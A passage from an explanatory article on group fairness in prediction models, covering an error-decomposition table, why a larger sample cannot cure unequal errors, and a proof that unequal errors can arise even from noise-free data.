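| Sharing a slope with group A | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | A separate slope, or more weight on group B |
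| Sampling error | 0.0125 | 0.00125 | More people |

Sampling ten times as many people would lower the total only from 4.075 to about 4.064. In this example, a lender would gain far more from buying a new kind of data about group B than from collecting more of the same records. A larger sample also can't fix noisy features or biased labels, which need repeated measurements or corrected losses like those used for arrest records.

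Even with clean records, no training method guarantees equal errors across groups. Than proves this with an extreme example in which a model learns from 1,000 correct records. Everyone in one group has the same outcome, so the model learns that group's pattern almost immediately. The other group contains 2,000 equally common types of people, and a single coin toss fixes the outcome for each type. A perfect rule would list the outcome for every type.

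But 1,000 records can cover at most half of the types. For the rest, the model can do no better than chance, so it is wrong half the time. Its expected error rate is therefore at least 25% in the varied group and could be zero in the uniform one, even though neither group's data contain any noise.

Than states the result as a lower bound of 1/4 on the expected ratio between the two groups' errors, with a minimum value for the denominator to keep the ratio finite. That bound is weak on its own, because equal errors would give a ratio of 1 and satisfy it. The example is more convincing, since any sensible method would predict the uniform group well and the varied group badly.

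It is also a worst case. With a fixed number of types, more records would eventually cover all of them and the gap would close. The proof avoids this by using a harder example for each sample size. Real people are usually more predictable. Similar people tend to have similar outcomes, so a model can make reasonable predictions about types missing from its data.
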